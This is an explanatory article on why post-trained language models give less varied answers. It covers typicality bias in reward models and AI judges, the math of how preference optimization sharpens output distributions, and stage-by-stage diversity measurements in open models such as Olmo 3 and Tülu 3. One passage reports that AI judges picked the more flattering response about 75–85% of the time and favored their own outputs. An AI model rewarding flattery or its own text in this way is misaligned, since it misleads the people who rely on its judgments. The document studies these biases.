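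*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) provides more direct evidence of typicality bias. It compared the scores that ten reward models gave to individual words as answers to short questions with how often each word appears in English. All ten models tended to score common words higher when the question asked for the best thing, eight when it asked for the greatest thing, and seven when it asked for the worst.

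Pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, which could have explained the result. But the effect remained when the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, and it got stronger for the question about the worst thing. They compare it to the mere-exposure effect in people. However, one-word answers are very different from real responses, and the finding doesn't show where the preference comes from. A reward model could have learned it from raters or inherited it from a language model trained to predict common words.

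A reward model may also favor text that is typical of particular AI models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested for this by comparing the probability one language model gives a response with the response's probability across several models, then checking whether reward-model scores followed the difference. It found signs of this bias for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which also supplied many of the responses in widely used preference data. The paper suggests that reward models may learn to recognize the style of the models whose responses they saw most during training. This familiarity differs from the kind in Zhang and colleagues' formula, because text can closely resemble Llama's output without being typical of human writing.

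### AI judges and predictable text

When developers use AI judges' decisions as preference data, any preferences the judges have enter training directly. Researchers usually describe the judges' preference for predictable text in terms of perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Predictable text has low perplexity.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of summaries with those of human experts. The summaries GPT-4 rated highest had lower perplexity on average than the ones the experts rated highest, and the summaries it rated poorly had higher perplexity. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings to summaries of less predictable source documents, while the experts' ratings showed no such relation. This second finding is harder to attribute to good judgment, because the predictability of the source document is not a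 quality of the summary.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared AI judges with people on the same pairs of responses. Nearly all the judges tended to favor the response with lower perplexity, and every judge's verdicts changed more with perplexity than people's did. The comparison partly avoids the confounding problem. If predictable responses were simply better, people should have favored them as much as the judges did, unless the judges detected merits that people missed.

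The same researchers asked whether AI judges favor their own writing because it has low perplexity for them. They found that judges preferred predictable text whether or not their own response was in the pair. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) later found that perplexity doesn't account for all of this favoritism. Among the most predictable quarter of responses, judges still favored their own, by a ratio of 1.48 on a coding test and 1.03 on a health test, where 1 would mean no favoritism. Perplexity therefore explains much of the bias on the health test but leaves a large part of it unexplained on the coding test.

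AI judges also exaggerate human preferences and add some that people lack. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human raters both favored longer responses, lists and bold text, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, which people did not. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. These judges chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

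If training makes a model's writing more predictable, it might also make the model favor predictable writing when it judges text. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, following each from its base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At every stage, they showed the model 200 pairs of stories written by the other family and asked which was better. They estimated how much its choices depended on the stories' predictability, holding length constant.

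Training made little difference. OLMo-2's base model slightly preferred the more predictable story, and its trained versions did so about as much. Zephyr's versions slightly preferred the less predictable story, if they had any preference. The best estimates put any increase in a trained judge's preference for the more predictable story below one percentage point, although the data are consistent with increases of up to 2.7 points on an average pair.

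These leans are smaller than the one in the HelpSteer ratings. When a choice is nearly even, an α of 0.57 is about 14 percentage points for each unit of average log-probability. OLMo-2's judges leaned toward the predictable story by 5 to 7 points per unit, and only the base model's lean was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is only a rough comparison, because the HelpSteer ratings come from people scoring helpfulness, while the OLMo-2 results come from small models choosing between stories. The earlier studies of AI judges used larger models and other kinds of text, so the new result doesn't overturn them.

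Nik Khah and Bahreini could not tell whether their judges were reacting to predictability or to something else about stories from later stages of training, because the more predictable story came from the later stage in nearly every pair. They claim only that any growth in the preference is small.

Training changed their judges more in other ways. Zephyr's judges came to favor longer stories more strongly, and when asked which of two stories was more creative, judges in both families became more sensitive to the order in which the stories appeared. Every judge reliably rated a story as better than a copy with its words in random order. When asked which was more creative, the base models still reliably chose the story, but none of the trained models did, and Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think that it took "creative" to mean "unusual".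 A single word in an AI judge's instructions can therefore lead it to err in the opposite direction from typicality bias.

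## How can a slight preference narrow a model's output?

Preference optimization converts small gaps in reward into large gaps in probability, so a slight typicality bias in the preference data can narrow a model's output. If raters chose the more familiar of two answers 54% of the time, a model that only copied their odds would give that answer 54% of the time, and the bias would do little harm. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for how much preference optimization narrows a model's output when the reward includes a typicality bias. The formula follows from its assumptions, but the narrowing it predicts depends heavily on answer length and on how the developer sets up training.

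### From reward to probability

For any one prompt, preference optimization looks for the response probabilities π(*y*) that make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The sums run over all possible responses *y*. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>.

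The logarithm of a fraction is the difference of two logarithms, so the penalty splits into two parts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this identity in a short proof:

$$-\beta\,\text{KL} = \beta H(\pi) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

*H*(π) is the entropy of the model's output. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer and highest when it gives every answer equally often. The penalty is therefore smaller when the model varies its answers and when it chooses answers that are probable under the starting model.

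In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the reward is true quality, *r*<sub>true</sub>, plus the typicality term α log π<sub>ref</sub> and noise that doesn't affect which response wins. The typicality term adds α to the weight that log π<sub>ref</sub> already has in the penalty, so the quantity to maximize becomes:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r_{\text{true}}(y) + (\alpha + \beta) \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta H(\pi)$$

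The probabilities that maximize it are

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{\beta} = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so each response's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total across all responses. These probabilities maximize the quantity above because that quantity equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

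The sharpening exponent γ is the ratio of the pull toward typical text to the pull toward variety. Without a typicality bias, the two are equal and γ is 1. Any positive bias α raises γ above 1, and a weaker penalty raises it further.

### Four equally good answers

Suppose a prompt has four equally good answers, and the starting model gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the answers are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all four and cancels. Let α be 0.5, a mild preference for familiar answers. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, raters with this preference choose the most common answer over the second most common 54% of the time, and over the rarest 67% of the time. If β is 0.25, γ is 3.

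Cubing the four probabilities gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1. The trained model therefore gives the answers with probabilities 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The most common answer used to be four times as likely as the rarest, and now it is 64 times as likely.

This model is still much more varied than an assistant that tells the same coffee joke five times in a row. It would give the same answer to five separate requests about 11% of the time, up from 1% before training. Raising the top answer's probability to 99% would require a γ of about 16, which means lowering β to about 0.033 if α stays at 0.5.

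Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a tiebreaker. When many answers are equally good, even a weak preference for familiar ones decides which the model gives. As the penalty weakens, γ grows without limit and the model converges on the answer the starting model was most likely to give.

The bias also matters when the answers aren't quite tied. The rarest of the four answers would have to be better than the most common one by (α + β) × log 4 to become equally likely. With these values that is a reward gap of 1.04, enough for 74% of unbiased raters to prefer the rarer answer. Without the bias, a gap that led 59% of raters to prefer it would be enough. The bias can therefore suppress an answer that most people would think better.

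The formula also applies to exact wordings rather than ideas, which gives a stock joke with a standard wording an advantage beyond how well known it is. Suppose that the starting model tells two coffee jokes with a probability of 0.2 each, but one always has the same wording while the other comes in ten versions with a probability of 0.02 each. With γ at 3, the fixed joke ends up 100 times as likely as all ten versions of the other combined.

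Raising the sampling temperature doesn't reverse this sharpening, because γ acts on the probabilities of whole responses, while temperature changes the choice of each word. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) trained a small model by DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. It often named the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the stories varied more, but many contained strings that aren't words.

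### The coefficient is per token

The formula takes an α for the whole response, but the 0.57 that Zhang and colleagues measured in HelpSteer is per token. Using it in the formula would greatly exaggerate the effect.

The formula can't be right if α is 0.57 for the whole response. Each extra token lowers a response's total log probability, typically by about one unit or more. A response 100 tokens longer than its rival would lose about 57 points of reward, so raters would almost never choose it, but they tend to favor longer responses.

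Dividing the coefficient by the number of tokens *N* converts it to a per-token value, so γ = 1 + 0.57/(*N*β). A reasonable value for β is 0.02. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports this value for InstructGPT, the OpenAI assistant that preceded ChatGPT, with the penalty measured against the fine-tuned model. For a response of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, γ is about 1.14. The table shows the effect on the four equally good answers at three lengths, assuming that all four are equally long.

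| Length of each answer | γ | Most common answer | Second | Third | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 200 tokens | 1.14 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 20 tokens | 2.4 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1 token | 29.5 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | ~0 | ~0 |

On these figures, the measured bias would barely narrow the choice between 200-token answers, but it would noticeably narrow the choice between 20-token jokes and almost eliminate it for one-word answers. The coffee joke is therefore a favorable example for the theory, unlike an essay. The estimates for short answers are extrapolations, though, because HelpSteer's raters mostly judged much longer text, and their preferences may not carry over to one-word answers.

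These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real assistant, mainly because β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. The best probabilities depend on reward divided by β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. In the 200-token example, doubling the scores would raise γ from 1.14 to 1.29. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the probabilities.

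Developers choose both the scale and β, and published values of β vary. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) used 0.04 with normalized rewards. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, but lowered it to 0.0325 for its largest reward models because that improved performance. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used 0.05 or 0.1, and notes that the numbers aren't directly comparable between PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, because they apply the penalty differently. If all these values shared one scale, γ at 200 tokens would be between 1.03 and 1.14. But *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* treats 0.001 as a common setting, which would make γ 3.9.

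The formula also describes a model that has reached the best possible score, but real training stops earlier. InstructGPT's developers trained it on about 256,000 responses to 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight responses per prompt. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under idealized learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes linearly during training. If training stopped halfway to the optimum on that logarithmic scale, a γ of 3 would become 2, and the four answers would have probabilities of 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Xiao and colleagues agree that stopping early reduces this kind of distortion but point out that it can't remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same target.

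InstructGPT's developers also mixed ordinary text into the reinforcement learning, using eight times as many text examples as training responses. This kept pulling the model toward what it had learned before post-training, an effect the formula doesn't include.

Zhang and colleagues also use one model in two roles. In their formula, π<sub>ref</sub> is both the measure of typicality and the starting model that the penalty protects. They measured typicality with base models, but developers usually start preference optimization from the fine-tuned model. When the two differ, their probabilities don't combine into a single power:

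$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In that case a typicality bias doesn't have to narrow the output. Suppose supervised fine-tuning had reversed the order of the four answers' probabilities, so that they were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 when preference optimization began. With the original α and β, the trained model would give the answers with probabilities 0.32, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.08, about as varied as before. The bias would mostly undo the fine-tuning. A complete reversal is unlikely, but the less the fine-tuned model resembles the base model, the less reliably γ predicts narrowing.

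### Narrowing without biased raters

A model's output can narrow even if raters have no taste for the familiar. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, and they show that it can happen when the reward model represents raters perfectly. For two possible responses, A and B, the odds that the trained model gives A are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

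where *p* is the share of raters who prefer A. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A and the starting model already gives it 80% of the time. With β at 1, the odds are 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1, so the model gives A 86% of the time. With β at 0.25, the raters' odds go up to the fourth power, and the model gives A 95% of the time. Neither figure matches the raters' 60%, and nothing in the calculation assumes that they made a mistake.

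The amplification is far greater at the values of β that developers use. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100, and they show that the result holds for DPO as well as RLHF. If raters split 80/20 and β is 0.1, a model that started with no preference ends up choosing the majority's response 99.9999% of the time. The researchers suggest that this could also hurt problem-solving. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one method and 40% use another, the same β produces a model that uses the more common method 98% of the time, even on problems that only the other method can solve.

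Xiao and colleagues found signs that the starting model accounts for a large share of the distortion in practice. They drew pairs of responses from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared how strongly each starting model and each reward model favored one response over the other. The starting models' preferences were very often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward models' preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, since each added token lowers a response's probability. If the starting model almost never gives a response, raters must prefer it very strongly for the tuned model to give it often, unless β is small.

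Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the narrowing or limits it. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, and describes the penalty as only opposing it. The two sides compare the trained model with different baselines. The penalty preserves variety compared with training without one, where the model would always produce the option that a 51% majority prefers. But the usual penalty is too weak to stop the model from exaggerating its raters' split, and it also carries over the starting model's preferences. According to Xiao and colleagues, replacing the KL divergence with another measure of drift doesn't stop those preferences from carrying over.

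*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* distinguishes two effects. The first is that small gaps in reward become enormous gaps in probability. A gap of 0.1, which corresponds to 52.5% of raters preferring one answer, makes that answer more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other when β is 0.001 and the starting model gave both the same probability. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the same gap makes it about 150 times as likely. A user would never see an answer with odds of 10<sup>43</sup> to 1 against it, although in theory every answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves.

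The other effect is that training does not change the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with exactly the same reward, whatever the value of β. The four answers in the earlier example would stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if raters had no preference among them. In mathematics training, every correct solution usually earns the same reward, so training cannot make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one.

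Slocum and colleagues suggest that if a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the trained model will choose one of them nearly all the time. That holds only when the split is slightly uneven. With a β of 0.02, a 52/48 split gives the preferred word a 98% share, but an exact 50/50 split leaves the words' shares unchanged. So even an explanation that doesn't assume biased raters needs some difference in reward.

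Exact ties are probably rare in practice, because a reward model always makes small errors. If it scores one of two equally good jokes 0.1 too high, training amplifies that error just as it would a real preference, so noise alone could narrow the model's output.

Sharpening can also be useful when some disagreement among raters is error. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in the data they used was probably random. Raising the odds of the majority's choice then works like taking a vote, and in their experiments quality fell when they moved too far toward matching the raters' split. A model that reproduced every split would sometimes give a bad answer because some raters had chosen it by mistake.

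### Telling the explanations apart

Examining the finished model isn't enough to separate these explanations. Training uses only which response won, so a 54/46 split has the same effect whether raters liked the familiar wording or thought the answer was better. The two explanations are also compatible, because a typicality bias can create the small gap in reward that the algorithm then amplifies. Separating them requires knowing how raters judge equally good answers, or changing the training and observing the effect.

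The most direct experiment would use answers that nobody has a good reason to rank, such as the sides of a die, and train the same starting model several times with different values of β. If raters have no preference and the reward model has picked up none, the trained models should keep the starting model's proportions at every value. If raters have a typicality bias, the output should concentrate more on the typical answers as β falls. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in ratings and observed narrow output from finished assistants, but they did not train models with and without the bias to connect the two.

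Answers that are better but less common would also distinguish the accounts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* includes a simulation in which a rare answer has a reward of 1.0, a common one has 0.75, and the starting model gives the common one about 6.7 times as often. When β is below about 0.13, the trained model switches to the rare, better answer. A typicality bias might prevent that switch. If α is above 0.13 for the whole response, the common answer has the higher total reward, and weakening the penalty can't change that. With the coefficient measured in HelpSteer, α is that large only for answers of about four tokens or fewer. For long answers, a model trained with a weak penalty should therefore favor the better answer even if raters are biased.

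The answer a model settles on can also help distinguish typicality bias from random errors in the reward model. Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order, so among equally good answers a typicality bias should always favor the one that was already most common, whereas random errors would favor an arbitrary one. The switch from 42 to 97 that Janus observed looks more like the effect of random errors, though RLHF was not involved.

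An example from Zhang and colleagues is harder to interpret. When they repeatedly asked an assistant to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. They also counted how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, as a stand-in for what would be typical for a base model. New York came first and California second, so by that measure sharpening alone should have favored New York. But New York and Washington, which came third, are also names of cities, so the count may overstate how often people write about those states. The base model's own probabilities for the fifty names would be a better test, which anyone could run on an open model whose developer has also released the base version.

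## At which stage of training is variety lost?

In most of the models researchers have measured, the largest single loss of variety comes at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses example responses and no preference data. Preference optimization then removes a good part of what is left. If biased ratings were the main reason that assistants repeat themselves, most of the loss should come during preference optimization instead. Researchers can make this comparison in open models whose developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage.

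### Following one base model through training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures output diversity in 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. All have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model. The Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct line, which answers directly, both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code.

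The researchers used 15 sets of prompts, ranging from math problems and news summaries to stories and contested opinions, and drew 16 responses to each prompt. A separate model turned every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The semantic diversity of the responses is one minus their average similarity:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

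Here *K* is 16, *e<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of response *i*, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *D* is 0 when all the responses mean the same thing and close to 1 when they have nothing in common. For Think models, the researchers deleted the written-out reasoning and measured only the final answers. The table shows the percentage of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

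| Line | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | 100 | – | – | 93 |

The Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning and another 4% during DPO, then regained that 4% during reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the finished model's loss therefore happened before it trained on any preference data. The Instruct line lost 38% during fine-tuning and 23% during DPO, so preference data played a larger role in its loss.

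The Instruct figures should be read carefully because the developers fine-tuned Instruct from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Diversity fell from 100 in the base model to 38 after Think's SFT, rose to 62 after fine-tuning on Instruct's examples, and fell to 39 after DPO. Nobody knows how much diversity the base model would have lost if the developers had fine-tuned it directly on Instruct's data.

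Measuring losses as a share of the base model's variety also makes the first stage's effect look larger. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that Instruct still had, or about 37%, roughly the same proportion as fine-tuning removed. Think had much less variety left before DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model gives similar responses, the preferred and rejected responses in its training pairs are both close to what it already produces, so DPO changes little. Instruct and Think also finished at nearly the same level, so DPO might have removed some of Think's variety if fine-tuning hadn't. The study didn't apply DPO directly to the base model, which would show how much variety preference optimization removes by itself.

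Even the 23% doesn't measure human taste, because the preference pairs didn't come directly from people comparing two answers. Think's pairs came from Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, and Instruct's data added pairs that a GPT model had judged. Either method could still introduce a preference for typical text.

The losses behind this average also differ by task. Typicality bias should matter most where many answers are equally good, as with jokes and stories. On story prompts, Instruct lost 49% of the base model's diversity at fine-tuning and 9% at DPO. On contested opinions, it lost 65% and 11%. Its heavy losses at DPO came on tasks with a narrower range of good answers, such as predicting a program's output (63%), summarizing news articles (53%) and answering factual questions (48%). So fine-tuning did most of the narrowing in both lines on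 the tasks where typicality bias should matter most.

RL-Zero's 93% suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model, even without a KL penalty, which Olmo's developers left out. Rewards from a program that checks answers don't favor a common correct answer over a rare one. But RL-Zero learned less. It solved 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think, and an AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Some of its variety survived because training had hardly changed how it writes.

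Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning narrows the answers. They made the Think models answer immediately and concluded that this recovers no variety and that the loss is built into the models. Their summarization results don't fit that conclusion well. Without reasoning, the finished Think model's diversity roughly doubled on all three summarization tasks, for example from 0.16 to 0.32 on TL;DR. Quality also fell sharply, so much of the added variety may have come from worse summaries. On most other tasks the change in diversity was small.

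The models' wording became more varied as their meaning narrowed. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so Think told much the same story in many different words. The base model's low score for distinct word sequences may partly reflect text that repeats itself. Still, the pattern is a poor match for Zhang and colleagues' formula, which concentrates probability on particular wordings.

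### Other open models

Zhang and colleagues' own measurements show a similar order of losses. They asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 to continue poems and scored the diversity of the results, with 100% meaning completely dissimilar. When they made an ordinary request for one poem, diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 71% of the total loss (24.6 of 34.6 points) therefore occurred before the model trained on preference data.

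Proportionally, the stages look more alike, since fine-tuning removed 54% of the variety and DPO removed 48% of what remained. A bias in Tülu's preference data could explain the loss at DPO, but the larger loss at fine-tuning must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues treat that loss as a tradeoff for teaching a model to follow instructions. They also found that a different prompt recovers much of the variety, so the finished model keeps at least some of its ability to vary its answers.

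By one measure, Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, also became less varied at every stage, including the final reinforcement learning, where Olmo 3's Think line had recovered slightly. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled ten responses per prompt from Olmo 2's base, SFT, DPO and final versions. They put the responses one after another into a base model and measured how surprising the last one still was. If the responses follow a pattern, the last one is easier to predict. They multiplied this surprise by a measure of coherence, so that random text wouldn't count as varied. However, the score could also fall because a model's responses became more typical, and so more predictable, even if the model didn't repeat itself more.

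The main dissenting paper, *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), attributes the loss of variety mostly to DPO rather than SFT. Liu sampled ten answers from each model to every question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and grouped answers with similar wording. For Zephyr, all ten answers fell into one group on 0.0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. But this measure counts only the questions on which all variety disappeared. It would miss a drop from ten distinct answers to five, so the low figure after SFT doesn't show that SFT had little effect on variety.

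Liu's best evidence that DPO reduces variety is the drop in the model's uncertainty about each next token, from 1.175 to 1.055 at SFT and then to 0.776 at DPO. However, this uncertainty and the variety of whole answers need not fall together. Liu also found almost no collapse in an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which gave uniform answers to only 0.5% of the questions. The larger Tülu 3 lost three quarters of its variety on poems, so the amount of variety a model loses seems to depend heavily on the task and the measure as well as on the training recipe.

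### Why earlier studies pointed to preference training

Much of the early evidence came from comparing fine-tuned models with models that had also gone through preference optimization. This comparison can show that preference optimization reduces variety, but not how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. Kirk and colleagues (2023), for example, found that output was less varied after RLHF than after SFT. Their result is less general than later citations suggest. They found a clear loss of variety in summarization, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but no meaningful difference in instruction following, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

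Studies of other tasks blamed other stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) traced the loss in creative tasks to the step that uses rewards. Peeperkorn and colleagues later found the steepest drop in storytelling at DPO, while Dang and colleagues attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT. Each study used its own models and data, so it is hard to separate the effect of a training method from the effect of the training data.

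Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of small models, only one of which in each pair had gone through preference optimization. They had each model play 150 people and name the color it associated with each of 199 words. They also asked which of two animals was more like a third, and did the same with politicians. They measured whether the simulated people differed from one another as real people do. Preference-trained models were generally less varied than their partners, though the Gemma pair was an exception under some settings.

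No model came close to human variety on the color task. People scored 15.8, and preference optimization lowered the models' scores by only about 0.5, so most of the gap already existed in the fine-tuned models before that step. The experiment couldn't show whether their base models had more variety. Only one pair included a base model, and Murthy and colleagues left out its results because many of its answers were invalid.

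### What narrows a model during fine-tuning

The simplest explanation for an early loss is that the fine-tuning examples are alike. The Think line trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's roughly 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including several GPT models, and this second round of fine-tuning restored a median of 40% of the variety the first had removed. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from many teachers when variety matters.

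The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because Instruct's examples also left out the written-out reasoning and included tasks in which the model calls other software. Karouzos and colleagues claim only that the loss of variety varies with the composition of the data.

Teacher models also make timing harder to use as evidence. GPT-4, one of Instruct's teachers, had gone through RLHF, so a student could pick up the taste of GPT-4's raters during SFT, before training on any preference data of its own. If variety is lost that early, the student's own preference data can't be the cause, but the teacher's raters still could be. Testing this would require comparing models trained on the outputs of preference-trained teachers with models trained on human writing, using the same prompts and number of examples.

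Skobelev and colleagues did part of this by fine-tuning models on human answers. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, which they call the collision probability:

$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

If people split evenly between two answers, two people chosen at random agree half the time. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, two of its answers match 68% of the time, so *R* is 0.68 / 0.5 = 1.36. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and one below 1 means it is too varied.

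With limited data, fine-tuning can leave a model with less or more variety than the distribution it is learning. A model fitted to a small sample learns some accidents of that sample, which tends to concentrate its answers. It also keeps part of its starting distribution, which may be broader or narrower than the one it is learning. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of the human and model distributions differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that learns its examples' distribution well enough must therefore have about the same variety.

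Four small assistants were tested on three large opinion surveys. Three of the four started out too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real respondents' answers, all four had ratios close to 1. On programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved them toward 1 from both sides.

This makes it hard to blame fine-tuning itself for the lost variety, although Zhang and colleagues list overfitting during SFT among the causes of mode collapse. Fine-tuning can even restore some of the variety that post-training had removed, as Instruct's partial recovery also suggests. Think was trained on millions of examples, so its narrowness more likely reflects what its teachers wrote than a shortage of data. However, the surveys had many people answering the same question, while a typical fine-tuning set has one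 or a few responses per prompt, and a single coffee joke doesn't show a model the range of possible ones.

The chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins, may also reduce a model's variety. Yun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that such templates themselves have this effect. Base models usually run without a template. Khoriaty and colleagues, for example, gave their base model raw prompts. Comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one can therefore mix the effects of training and the template, so that the whole loss appears to come from SFT. Running the same checkpoint with and without its template would separate the two effects.

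### Tracing a stock story to its training data

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traces a pattern in assistants' stories to the documents they may have learned it from. Hamilton and Mimno asked four small assistants from different developers for a story, 5,000 times each, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". Half of the stories had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 stock words, most of them names and occupations, appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

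One of the four was an Olmo 3 model, whose developers publish its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. They measured how often "Elias" appeared per million words:

| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's pre-training data | 4.0 |
| Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data | 52.7 |
| Stories the four assistants wrote | 2,428 |

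The name is 13 times as common in the post-training stories as in the fiction that the base model learned from, and the assistants use it 46 times as often as the post-training stories do. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 contain at least one of the stock words. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* says this traces the pattern to its source, but Hamilton and Mimno say that the words' frequency in the data can't explain how much they dominate. Showing that those stories cause the habit would require retraining the model without them.

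The pattern fits the typicality explanation badly. By word counts, a lighthouse keeper called Elias is rare both in published fiction and in the text that trains a base model, so amplifying what was already common should not produce him. The counts aren't decisive, because a base model might still favor such a story when asked only for "a story". The Olmo 3 base model is public, so researchers could measure this directly.

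The stock words become more common in the later stages of Olmo 3's training data, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Preference data might reward these words, but the counts can't establish this because Hamilton and Mimno included only the preferred response in each DPO pair. If the rejected stories contain words like "lighthouse" just as often, the pairs don't train the model to use them more.

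Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models toward safe material. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and some contain adult content, which the finished model normally avoids. Quiet stories, such as one about a lighthouse, would be among the few kinds left. Developers' rewards would then be biased toward harmless stories, which are not necessarily familiar ones. They leave the idea for others to test.

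### How much of the loss is bad answers disappearing?

A base model's variety includes wrong answers, rambling and text that ignores the question. Losing those is an improvement, so a fall in diversity overstates the harm. To estimate by how much, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks where a program can check each response. They measured variety among all 16 responses and among the correct ones alone. If variety falls among all the responses but not among the correct ones, training has only removed errors.

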